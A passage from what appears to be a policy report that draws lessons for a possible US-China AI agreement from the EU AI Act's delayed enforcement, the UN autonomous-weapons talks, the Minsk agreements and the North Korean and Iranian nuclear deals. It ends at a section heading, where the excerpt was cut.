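The order of the dates is also awkward. If a company meets each deadline on the last day, its auditor will have no minimum standards to audit against in January. Its board committee will meet on the day the standards take effect, when it can confirm that they exist but not that they work. A second review a few months later would be more informative.

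Even so, four weeks is very little time to appoint an auditor and an internal team. The companies can move this fast partly because they have promised fairly little. The auditor may not add much at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

The controls monitor for models entering systems unexpectedly, so they should detect the kind of incident that the US-China channel is meant for. But no milestone requires a company to report its findings to the government, so Washington would still need the reporting rule that Triolo describes. Chinese officials could see from public announcements that a company had hired an auditor, but they would have to take the auditor's findings on trust.

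### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Trump and Xi could reach an understanding in an afternoon partly because they needed no other country's consent. Also in November, scores of countries spent a week in Geneva discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

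UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting them. Activists said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and they blamed military powers, including Russia and the United States, for blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had settled for a 14th year of talks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could view it positively or negatively.

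US resistance in Geneva is easier to reconcile with what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen if Bessent's narrower wording is accurate. A government can promise that a human will launch every major operation and still want weapons that choose their own targets once the operation has begun. But if the leaders meant "any military decisions", the United States resisted a principle in Geneva that its president had accepted in Shenzhen.

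The Geneva mandate is at least a published decision with a date, and other governments can hold its supporters to it. But the date is only a deadline for diplomats to finish their work on a possible accord, and no army has to give anything up in 2028. Russia or the United States could also use the same consensus rule to block the next step.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines did this, and the resulting 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. They would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, which would then bind few of the armies most able to build them.

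## The timetable of the European Union's AI Act

The European Union makes most of its laws by majority vote, so no single government could block its AI Act the way one country can block the Geneva talks. The Act binds all 27 member states. Its bans on some uses of AI apply first, and the duties that depend on new institutions apply later. The Act's first two years show how far enforcement institutions can lag behind the bans.

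Article 113 sets the dates. The EU changed several of them in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The timetable now runs like this:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the bans; duties on new general-purpose models; deadline for each state to name its authorities |
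| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models; most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
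| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

General-purpose models include frontier models. High-risk systems are mostly narrower. They include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### The first bans

The first bans cover social scoring, manipulative AI and some uses of biometrics, such as real-time facial recognition. They applied from February 2025, but regulators could not fine companies for breaking them until the penalty rules took effect that August. NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement* incorrectly reported in February that companies could already face penalties. Even before August, someone harmed by a banned system could go to a national court.

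Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* explains that most of the powers to investigate started on the Act's general start date in August 2026, although many reports said they all started in August 2025. In the meantime, a national authority could in principle fine a company but could not fully rely on the Act to obtain the evidence.

Many states had no authority anyway. Ireland made its first appointments by law four days before the deadline of 2 August 2025, and Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight* ranks it among the first six states to do so. Germany's regulator took on the role only in the summer of 2026, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that on 2 December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator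 and eleven other states had only temporary ones. That leaves 13 of the 27 member states with permanent appointments.

The early bans had little visible effect. The Commission published guidelines on them two days after they took effect, and no authority appears to have announced a fine under them by December 2026. Companies may have quietly dropped banned products or never sold them in Europe, but regulators could not easily have found out.

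Hungary passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events, which legal experts say the Act prohibits, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. The Act relies on each member state to name the authority that would investigate such a case. In November 2026 Hungary was still among six states that had not named one, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

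### A year without an enforcer

The duties on general-purpose models took effect a year before anyone could enforce them. Developers had to comply at once for new models but have until August 2027 for older ones, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They could show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

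The missing powers mattered in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because hackers might misuse it. Commission officials met the company several times but could not get access to the model. A spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

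The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, first used its powers on 29 August 2026, 27 days after receiving them. It sent formal requests for information about safety and security, and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they went to developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these companies may not have broken any rule, since their models could be old enough to have until 2027 to comply. But they also skipped the informal talks, which would have been little burden, and this suggests that a duty without an enforcer mainly influences companies that were already willing to comply.

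### Why the high-risk dates moved

The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into requirements a company can test. In late 2024, Mozilla's Tasos Stampelos said that compliance would depend on the standards and guidelines still to come. The European Commission formally requested standards in 2023 and again in 2025, but the standards were not ready as August 2026 approached. The Omnibus attributes the change of dates to delays in the standards, the guidance and the setting up of national authorities. The Commission had warned in its proposal that these delays would raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation.

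In November 2025 the Commission first proposed that the duties start after it formally confirmed that standards, guidelines and other support were adequate, rather than on fixed new dates. The duties would apply six months after confirmation for the listed uses and twelve months after it for products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A confirmation on 1 January 2027, for example, would have started the duties for listed uses on 1 July, five months before the end date. The Commission says in its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that the Act's original timetable "did not match the time required for the implementation processes".

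National governments and the European Parliament rejected the trigger and kept the end dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies now know when their duties start, but the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner. The standards could still be late, and the Commission plans to publish guidelines to fill any gap.

The best argument for the delay is that, without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and a regulator may later disagree. Small companies are least able to bear this burden. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi joined the calls for postponement in September 2025. However, the Commission also says in its slides that the standards are voluntary and that companies can comply without them. This weakens the case for waiting, because the missing standards only made compliance more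 expensive.

Opponents of a delay thought it would reward the governments that had caused part of the problem. In September 2025, 31 digital rights groups wrote that every further delay risked undermining people's rights and the EU's credibility. They also said the Commission's unresponsiveness had made governments hesitate. That week a Commission official ruled out a moratorium on the whole Act, and about two months later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The two positions are consistent, but a government that had put off naming a regulator could reasonably conclude that the EU would adjust the deadline.

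Some effects of the delay will last beyond the new dates, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that if one unit is sold before the duties begin, later units of the same model are also exempt. Companies therefore have 16 more months to bring listed-use systems to market under this exemption, and 12 more months for products. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

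The delay also left some rules without effect, even though they were not postponed. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. Nobody can use this right until the definition of high-risk applies, because no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

Parliament and the national governments agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026 and adopted it in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Companies that had spent money preparing for the August deadline gained no advantage over those that had bet on a delay.

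### The bans of December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the slow duties but added two quick ones. In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained a picture-editing feature, and users of the social network X created large numbers of sexualised fake images of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how European authorities opened investigations almost immediately, but under the EU's laws on online platforms and data protection. Authorities were already in place to enforce those laws.

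The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over eleven months after the scandal began. They forbid anyone to sell or provide an AI system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A general image generator is also illegal if such misuse is foreseeable and reproducible and its provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The bans also forbid using any system for these purposes. Köver explains that someone who strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model is responsible for the result as if it were a new system.

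Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that in June many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the bans. On the bans' first day, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by UA.News. The Commission's first step that day, again under the platform law, was to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Its guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

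It is too early to judge the ban from one day's count, and some of the sites may disappear once regulators act. But the count does show that a ban needs someone with the power and staff to shut sites down, even when anyone with a browser can see that they are still running.

### What rivals could borrow

The Act never orders a developer to stop training, and the Omnibus states that the new bans should not prevent providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities. The Act therefore offers little evidence about how a compute threshold would work, but better evidence about institutions. Twenty-seven governments with experienced civil services had a year to name an authority, often one that already existed, and many failed to do so. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China 120 days to declare their chips, a harder task in a third of the time.

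Missed deadlines do little damage inside the EU. Belgium gains no lead over France by having no AI regulator, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, so the other states had no reason to stop meeting their own obligations in response. The most advanced models also come mainly from American and Chinese companies, and no member state has to worry that its neighbour will get ahead while it waits. If the United States had halted training and China were late in setting up an inspectorate, the United States would probably not wait sixteen months before resuming.

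The EU can also pressure a state that falls behind. The Commission can send a formal notice, usually giving the government two months to reply, then a formal opinion, and finally take the state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Governments still routinely miss deadlines. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* describes one round in which 26 states received notices over gas market rules and all 27 over industrial pollution. Over the missing AI regulators, the Commission has reported only sending "high-level political letters", and Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked it to open formal proceedings. Two rival states in an AI agreement would have no such court, and no executive that both accept.

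Companies are easier to discipline than states. The AI Office can inspect business premises, sometimes with a national judge's permission, and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines. American developers want to sell in Europe, so they have a strong reason to answer the office's questions. Market access therefore serves as an outside stake (Section 2), but the United States and China have less market access to withhold from each other.

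A joint office might still save rivals some effort. The Commission estimated that supervising certain AI systems centrally would take 53 additional full-time posts, compared with 117 if member states did the same work separately. But this saving is small next to the political difficulty of letting a rival's officials into a national laboratory, and each government would probably also want its own inspectors.

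The proposed trigger is the part of the EU's experience most useful to rivals, even though the EU rejected it. A duty would have taken effect once the institutions it depended on were ready, or on a final date if they were still not ready. But the Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines were adequate, and neither Washington nor Beijing would give the other that role. Both would also have to keep to the final date. The EU moved its original date by majority vote, which bound any state that disagreed. Between two rivals, a postponement needs the consent of both, so the party that is ready can demand something in return, and the other may let the date pass.

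## The Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine

In the Minsk agreements, Ukraine promised to adopt a new constitution by the end of 2015, as part of a settlement that would give it back control of its eastern border. The deadline passed without a new constitution or the return of border control, and for six more years Ukraine and Russia each insisted that the other had to act first.

The war had begun in 2014. Protesters drove out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, after he refused to sign an agreement with the European Union, and Russia then annexed Crimea. In Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, Russian-backed insurgents seized towns and proclaimed "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk. Ukrainian forces had almost defeated the insurgents by August, when up to 6,500 Russian troops invaded and crushed a large Ukrainian force at Ilovaisk (Allan, 2020, *The Minsk Conundrum*). A first agreement,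 signed that September in Minsk, the capital of Belarus, did not stop the fighting. In February 2015, while Ukrainian troops were losing the town of Debaltseve, the leaders of Germany and France brokered the Package of Measures, better known as Minsk II.

### From ceasefire to constitution

The Package has 13 points, and the UN Security Council endorsed it within a week. These are the ones that matter for the order, from the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Package of Measures for the Implementation of the Minsk Agreements* (2015):

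| Point | Obligation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ceasefire | 15 February 2015 |
| 2 | Both sides pull back heavy weapons, leaving a zone 50 to 140 km wide | Start by day 2 of the ceasefire, finish within 14 days |
| 4 | Talks begin on local elections in the separatist areas | Day 1 of the withdrawal |
| 6 | Both sides release all prisoners | Day 5 after the withdrawal |
| 12 | The separatist areas hold local elections to international standards | None |
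| 11 | Ukraine adopts a decentralising constitution and a permanent law on "special status" for the separatist areas | End of 2015 |
| 9 | Ukraine regains full control of the border | Starts the day after the elections, ends after the political settlement |
| 10 | All foreign forces leave Ukraine | None |

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both countries belong, would monitor the ceasefire and the withdrawal.

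The ninth point caused most of the trouble. Ukraine would regain control of its border with Russia "starting on day 1 after the local elections" and ending "after the comprehensive political settlement", meaning both the elections and the constitutional reform. Ukraine also had to carry out that reform "in consultation with and upon agreement by" representatives of the separatist areas. The separatists, who received weapons across the open border, could therefore decide whether Ukraine had done enough to regain control of it. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), thought this effectively let Russia make that decision.

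Even the official English texts differ on when election talks start. In the Security Council's version, they start "on day 1 of the withdrawal" of heavy weapons. In the UN translation of the copy that Russia's ambassador circulated (Churkin, 2015, *Letter dated 12 February 2015 from the Permanent Representative*), they start "on the first day following the withdrawal", which is about two weeks later if the withdrawal goes to plan. If the withdrawal never finishes, the second wording means that the talks never have to begin, and Allan thinks Ukraine could credibly read the clause that way.

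### Security first or status first

Ukraine wanted a lasting ceasefire, the departure of Russian troops and control of the border before any elections, arguing that a vote under armed occupation could not be fair. It would give Donbas some additional powers only afterwards. Russia wanted the elections, an amnesty and special status for Donbas in the constitution first, and the border handed over last. *Destined for deadlock* (Åtland, 2020) calls these the "9–11" and "11–9" sequences, after the agreement's points on the border (9) and the constitution (11).

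Both countries could find support in the text. Russia could cite the ninth point almost word for word. Ukraine could cite the tenth, which requires foreign forces to leave and sets no conditions, and the twelfth, which requires elections to meet OSCE standards.

Russia also denied that it had any obligations under the agreements. Its ambassador to Ukraine signed the Package, but the text never names Russia. "Russia is not mentioned in them," its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said of the agreements in 2019. In a separate declaration, President Putin and the Ukrainian, German and French leaders promised only to "use their influence on the relevant parties". Russia presented itself as a mediator in a civil war that Ukraine had to settle with two separatist leaders, though those leaders depended on Russian support to survive. The models in Section 2 assume that each side has obligations, but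 by Russia's account it had none and so could never be in default.

Each side could point to a real failure by the other. Fighting at Debaltseve continued past the ceasefire date, and Ukrainian troops had to withdraw from the town on 18 February. Russian forces stayed in Donbas, and Ukraine had not changed its constitution by the deadline. Given the order in which each government wanted the steps carried out, each then had a good reason to wait. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a vague reference to an end goal replaced the concrete set of measures after the deadline, while politicians on both sides routinely blamed each other.

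Ukraine had already tried making concessions first. Eleven days after the first Minsk agreement, its parliament passed a temporary law that let the separatist areas form their own police and appoint judges, and scheduled local elections there for 7 December 2014. The separatists instead held their own elections on 2 November, in breach of the agreement, and used the results to install new leaders.

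### The amendments of August 2015

President Petro Poroshenko tried to deliver the constitutional reform. On 31 August 2015 he put draft amendments on decentralisation to parliament, which approved them at first reading. Rioting in Kyiv that day led to the deaths of four law enforcement officers, although, according to Allan, the draft did not even refer to special status. The amendments went no further, and parliament dropped them from its agenda in 2019. It kept renewing the temporary 2014 law instead.

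Final approval would have needed two thirds of parliament's 450 members, or 300 votes. Åtland writes that Ukraine's negotiators must have known this would be difficult, if not impossible, in the time allowed. They had made the promise under threat of a larger war, and Moscow could treat a failed vote as bad faith (Section 2).

The amendments would probably not have satisfied Russia anyway. In May 2015 the separatists published a longer list of demands, which Putin's adviser Vladislav Surkov had coordinated. They wanted the right to sign agreements with foreign states, legal responsibility for the border with Russia, and a constitutional clause committing Ukraine to neutrality.

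### The Steinmeier formula

In autumn 2015 the German foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed a compromise on whether elections or special status should come first. Ukraine did not want to grant special status to leaders who had not been properly elected, and the separatists did not want to hold elections under Ukrainian law without knowing what powers the winners would have. Under his formula, the special-status law would take effect provisionally on the day of the elections and become permanent once the OSCE's election office reported that the vote had been largely free and fair. Ukraine would then regain control of the border.

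This design is sensible for a single exchange because the two steps happen on the same day, an outside body judges the result, and the concession lapses if the judgement is unfavourable. But the formula kept Russia's sequence, in which troop withdrawal and the return of border control came after the elections, so Ukraine still had to hold elections under occupation. Kyiv conceded the provisional law, and no Russian obligation took effect in return.

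Poroshenko was sceptical, and there was little serious discussion of the formula until Volodymyr Zelensky, who had campaigned on ending the war, became president in 2019. Moscow made acceptance of the formula a condition for a summit. Zelensky accepted it in October and, after sharp criticism at home, promised not to allow elections while Russian troops remained. The four leaders met in Paris that December and made some progress on prisoners and mine clearance, but little or none on elections, special status or the border.

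### What the monitors recorded

According to Åtland, the parties had not fully carried out any of the 13 points by early 2020. OSCE monitors counted ceasefire violations throughout. The totals below come from Åtland's article for 2016 to 2018, the Kyiv Post for 2019 and 2020, and the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV for the last figure.

| Year | Ceasefire violations recorded |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 316,397 |
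| 2017 | 401,336 |
| 2018 | 312,554 |
| 2019 | 299,633 |
| 2020 | 134,767 |
| 2021 | almost 94,000 |

Violations fell in 2020 because of a new ceasefire on 27 July, after which the daily average dropped from 623 to 33. The political clauses were still stalled, so the two sides could largely stop shooting without settling anything else. But in December 2021 the daily average was about five times that of a year earlier, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE*.

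These counts also depend on where the monitors could go. Their mandate entitled them to safe access throughout Ukraine, as the OSCE (2021) noted after armed groups twice turned a patrol back in the Luhansk region. In 2020 they met almost 850 restrictions on their movement, 96% of them in areas outside government control, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year*. In 2021 they met 851, along with 2,386 cases of signal interference. By November 2021 the restrictions in separatist areas were "effectively preventing" the mission's work, according to an OSCE statement reported by the Russian news agency TASS. A low count from those areas could therefore mean that there was little shooting or that no monitors were there to record it.

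The monitors had no power to act on what they found, and the agreements had no procedure for punishing a violation. More than a million recorded violations therefore gave neither side any new right or duty. On 21 February 2022 Russia recognised the two "people's republics" as independent states, and three days later it invaded the rest of Ukraine. *False Hopes and Broken Promises on the Road to War* (Baev, 2024) describes the end of the process as an "abject breakdown".

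### Was the order to blame?

*Lessons from Minsk II for the Ukraine peace talks* (Brussels Signal, 2025) calls the agreement's unclear terms and sequencing a primary flaw, and says disagreement over the sequence produced perpetual deadlock. If that is the main explanation, better drafting might have saved the agreement. Åtland quotes the scholar Mikhail Troitskiy, who thinks there were "considerable chances" to clarify the agreement and carry it out. Åtland himself describes a "sequencing trap" but doesn't think it was merely technical, because Ukraine and Russia fundamentally distrusted each other.

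Allan thinks the dispute over the order of steps was a symptom of a deeper conflict over Ukraine's sovereignty. In his view, Ukraine saw the agreements as a way to restore its sovereignty and Russia saw them as a way to break it, and they could not compromise because a state is either sovereign or not. Each government therefore wanted the order that would lead to the outcome it sought. Chatham House's *Why Minsk-2 cannot solve the Ukraine crisis* repeated this argument in February 2022, the month of the invasion.

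One way to test Allan's view is to imagine the parties carrying out all 13 points at once, so that nobody had to go first. They would still have had to decide which constitution Ukraine adopted. Russia wanted one that would give its allies in Donbas a lasting hold over the government in Kyiv. In a Ukrainian poll of February 2020, 62% opposed constitutional special status for the occupied areas and 21% supported it. A perfect sequence would have brought the parties to this disagreement sooner but would not have resolved it.

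In *Commitment problems and the failure of the Minsk process*, the political scientist Paul D'Anieri (2023) argues that incompatible aims are not enough to explain the failure. War is so costly, he argues, that some agreement should always be better for both sides than fighting, however much their goals conflict. He attributes the two sides' failure to reach and keep such an agreement to the commitment problem (Section 2). He thinks that only guarantees from third parties could solve this problem, but that governments would doubt those guarantees too.

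The temporary law of 2014 is some evidence for D'Anieri's view. Ukraine's parliament granted the separatist areas police forces and a say over judges, so autonomy was a matter of degree and Ukraine could accept some of it, at least under military pressure. Much of Ukraine's objection to special status was also about how Russia would use it later. If Ukraine had trusted Russia to leave it alone, it could have conceded more, so the dispute over sovereignty was partly about Russia's future conduct.

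But his argument implies that a better bargain should have existed without identifying it. Åtland lists the outcomes that all sides could accept at the start of the talks as a ceasefire, monitoring, prisoner exchanges, a dialogue on status and "constitutional reform". The parties agreed on constitutional reform only because they meant different things by it. If Russia was willing to bear almost any wartime losses to control Ukraine, there may have been no lasting settlement that both sides preferred to fighting. Allan's explanation therefore seems stronger for the political half of the Package. D'Anieri's helps explain why even the military half kept breaking down, although both sides had something to gain from it.

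Under either explanation, the order of steps was not the root cause. But the muddled order still did damage, because it let each side refuse to act while claiming to follow the text and made it hard for outsiders to say who was in breach. It also weakened the one outside incentive in the process. The United States and the EU had linked most of their sanctions on Russia to the implementation of Minsk, but, as Allan points out, they never said what implementation meant. Russia could not know exactly what would get the sanctions lifted.

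### What a drafter can use under either explanation

An agreement has to name each state whose conduct it depends on and give that state duties of its own. If the state's aims are incompatible with the deal, it will probably refuse, and the others will find out before they have given anything up. If the problem is trust, the others will at least have a promise to hold it to. In an AI agreement, a government might make Russia's argument that it is only a bystander when a private developer or a data centre abroad carries out a training run that the government could have stopped.

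The party that benefits from a delay should not decide whether the condition for ending it has been met. Minsk II gave that decision to the separatists. Steinmeier's proposal to have the OSCE judge was an improvement, but it covered only the elections. A government's partner also should not have to rely on a vote that the government cannot secure. The parties could have let Poroshenko lose the vote without breaking his word, either by waiting for Ukraine's parliament to vote before making anything else depend on the result or by agreeing in advance what would happen if it voted no.

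Before negotiating the order of steps, negotiators could ask each government to write down separately what it expects the situation to be once every party has met its obligations. Ukraine and Russia would have agreed on little beyond the ceasefire. When the answers differ that much, an immediate stop is worth more if it doesn't depend on the settlement. Allan recommended using Minsk in roughly this way, mainly to manage the conflict, and Bond credited the process with reducing the violence despite its flaws. The lull after July 2020 supports them, but it was fading within a year and a half, so a stop without a settlement needs regular renewal and monitors with access to both sides of the line.

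## The nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran

Unlike the Minsk agreements, two nuclear deals began with stops that lasted. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its production of plutonium. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and took two thirds of its centrifuges out of use. IAEA inspectors confirmed that both countries kept to these limits for years. The North Korean deal still broke down over an activity that the inspectors were not monitoring, and the Iranian deal unravelled after the United States withdrew.

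A country can obtain the explosive for a nuclear bomb in two ways. It can run a reactor and then separate out the plutonium that forms in the fuel, a step called reprocessing. Or it can enrich uranium, spinning it in centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Fuel for most power stations contains up to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%.

### Oil now, reactors later

In March 1993 North Korea gave 90 days' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice with one day to go. Negotiators initially tried to avoid the question of who should act first by scheduling both sides' steps for the same day. History News Network describes the plan for "Super Tuesday" in March 1994, when the IAEA would inspect the Yongbyon nuclear site, the two Koreas would resume talks, the United States and South Korea would call off a military exercise, and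 Washington and Pyongyang would announce their next round of talks. The plan failed within weeks, after North Korea kept the inspectors from taking some samples and the talks between the Koreas broke down. Acting on the same day protects both sides only if each can finish its part that day, and an inspection takes longer.

US and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It spread the exchange over about nine years, according to the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994):

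| When | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 month | Freezes its reactors and related facilities, under IAEA monitoring | |
| Within 3 months | Reduces barriers to trade | Reduces barriers to trade; starts oil deliveries, which rise to 500,000 tons a year |
| Within 6 months | | Makes "best efforts" to conclude a contract for new reactors |
| Once the contract exists | Readmits routine inspectors to sites outside the freeze | |
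| When a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Accounts to the IAEA for all its nuclear material | Delivers key nuclear parts afterwards |
| On completion (target 2003) | Finishes dismantling its old reactors | Finishes two new reactors |

The new reactors were light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons. The oil replaced the energy North Korea gave up by freezing its old reactors.

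The freeze worked. North Korea shut down its one working reactor at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger ones. It also agreed to seal its reprocessing facilities, according to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, stayed in storage under IAEA seal. Inspectors lived near the site for eight years and found no breach of the freeze.

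The reactors went much more slowly. KEDO, the consortium that was to build them, dates its founding to 9 March 1995. The supply contract was due by April but was not ready until December. Builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002, months before the target year. Oil shipments were often late too. The deal was an executive agreement, so it did not need the Senate's consent, but Congress still played a critical role in carrying it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress 18 days after the signing.

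President Clinton had tried to make the reactors more certain by promising, in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange them. If the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would try to supply reactors from the United States. That required Congress's approval, so he could not guarantee the reactors, which mattered most to North Korea.

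North Korea had exchanged an immediate stop for a structural project. It took most of the early risk, though it could end the freeze within months. The largest obligations on both sides came at the end, whereas under the step-size condition in Section 2, steps should shrink over time. A reactor also generates no electricity until it is finished, so by 2002 the oil was almost the only benefit North Korea had received from the energy side of the deal.

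### Enrichment and the collapse of 2002

The freeze covered plutonium. In the Framework, North Korea also promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced uranium enrichment, but no inspector had the job of checking this. A centrifuge plant for enriching uranium is easier to hide than a reactor, and the wider accounting of North Korea's nuclear program that might have revealed one was years away.

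In October 2002, US officials visiting Pyongyang said they knew of a secret enrichment programme. They reported that their hosts had admitted to it, but North Korea denied making the admission. There is good evidence that North Korea had bought centrifuge technology from Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, but it is much less clear how far the programme had gone. US intelligence initially thought a plant might be running by the middle of the decade, but later became less confident. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working plant in 2010.

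The two governments also disagreed about when full inspections were due. The fact sheet *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* contrasts the agreement's text, which required full compliance before delivery of the key nuclear parts, with US demands for earlier action. The IAEA expected its accounting to take three or four years, so Washington wanted it to start well before the parts were ready. Because the agreement specified when the inspections had to be finished but not when they had to begin, North Korea could answer that it owed nothing until a "significant portion" of the project was complete.

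In November 2002 KEDO decided to suspend the oil shipments. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its reactor, removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, later said it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Washington had responded to a suspected breach involving uranium enrichment by withholding the oil it supplied in return for the plutonium freeze. The argument for this was that continuing to reward a cheat invites more cheating. But the enrichment plant was probably still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, while the plutonium in the rods was months away from use. Continuing the oil shipments while negotiating over enrichment would have rewarded North Korea for a while, but it might have kept the plutonium, the more urgent danger, under seal.

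### A temporary stop, then the Iran deal

The negotiations with Iran also started with a stop, but it applied only while the parties worked on a larger agreement. Under an interim plan with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% on 20 January 2014. It also diluted or converted all its uranium gas enriched to 20%, and installed no major parts at its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. In return, Iran received about $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments over the first six months, some of them tied to progress in diluting the 20% stock. The plan was due to last six months, but the parties extended it three times, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015).

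This stop was only partial, because Iran kept enriching uranium to lower levels, and its stock grew by about 460 kg between August and November 2015. But the most dangerous work paused for two years, and in return the six powers gave up only what they could bear to lose.

Negotiators finished the JCPOA on 14 July 2015, and the UN Security Council endorsed it six days later. An annex to the deal, which the EU's diplomatic service publishes as *Annex V*, orders its main obligations by four named days:

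| Day | Date under the deal | What brings it about | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | 90 days pass after the Council's endorsement | The deal takes effect and both sides prepare |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms that Iran has done its listed nuclear tasks | The UN, EU and United States lift or stop applying nuclear sanctions |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 | Eight years pass, or the IAEA first concludes that all Iran's nuclear material is in peaceful use | The EU ends more sanctions; the US government asks Congress to repeal others; Iran's government asks parliament to ratify wider inspections |
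| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | Ten years pass and UN sanctions have not returned | The EU ends its remaining nuclear sanctions and the Security Council closes the file |

Before Implementation Day, the EU had to adopt its law lifting sanctions and the US president had to issue his waivers, both written to take effect on that day. Iran could therefore read the legal acts that would bring it relief while it was still dismantling centrifuges. This approach is useful when legislation is slow, because a government can pass the law early and the other side still benefits only after it has done what it agreed to do.

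The Iran deal left the votes that neither government could guarantee until eight years later. The US and Iranian governments promised only to "seek" them, so a defeat in Congress or in Iran's parliament would not have put either government in breach. This avoided the problem Poroshenko faced over Ukraine's constitution. But until those votes, most US sanctions relief would depend on presidential waivers, which a new president could stop issuing.

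### The report that released the sanctions relief

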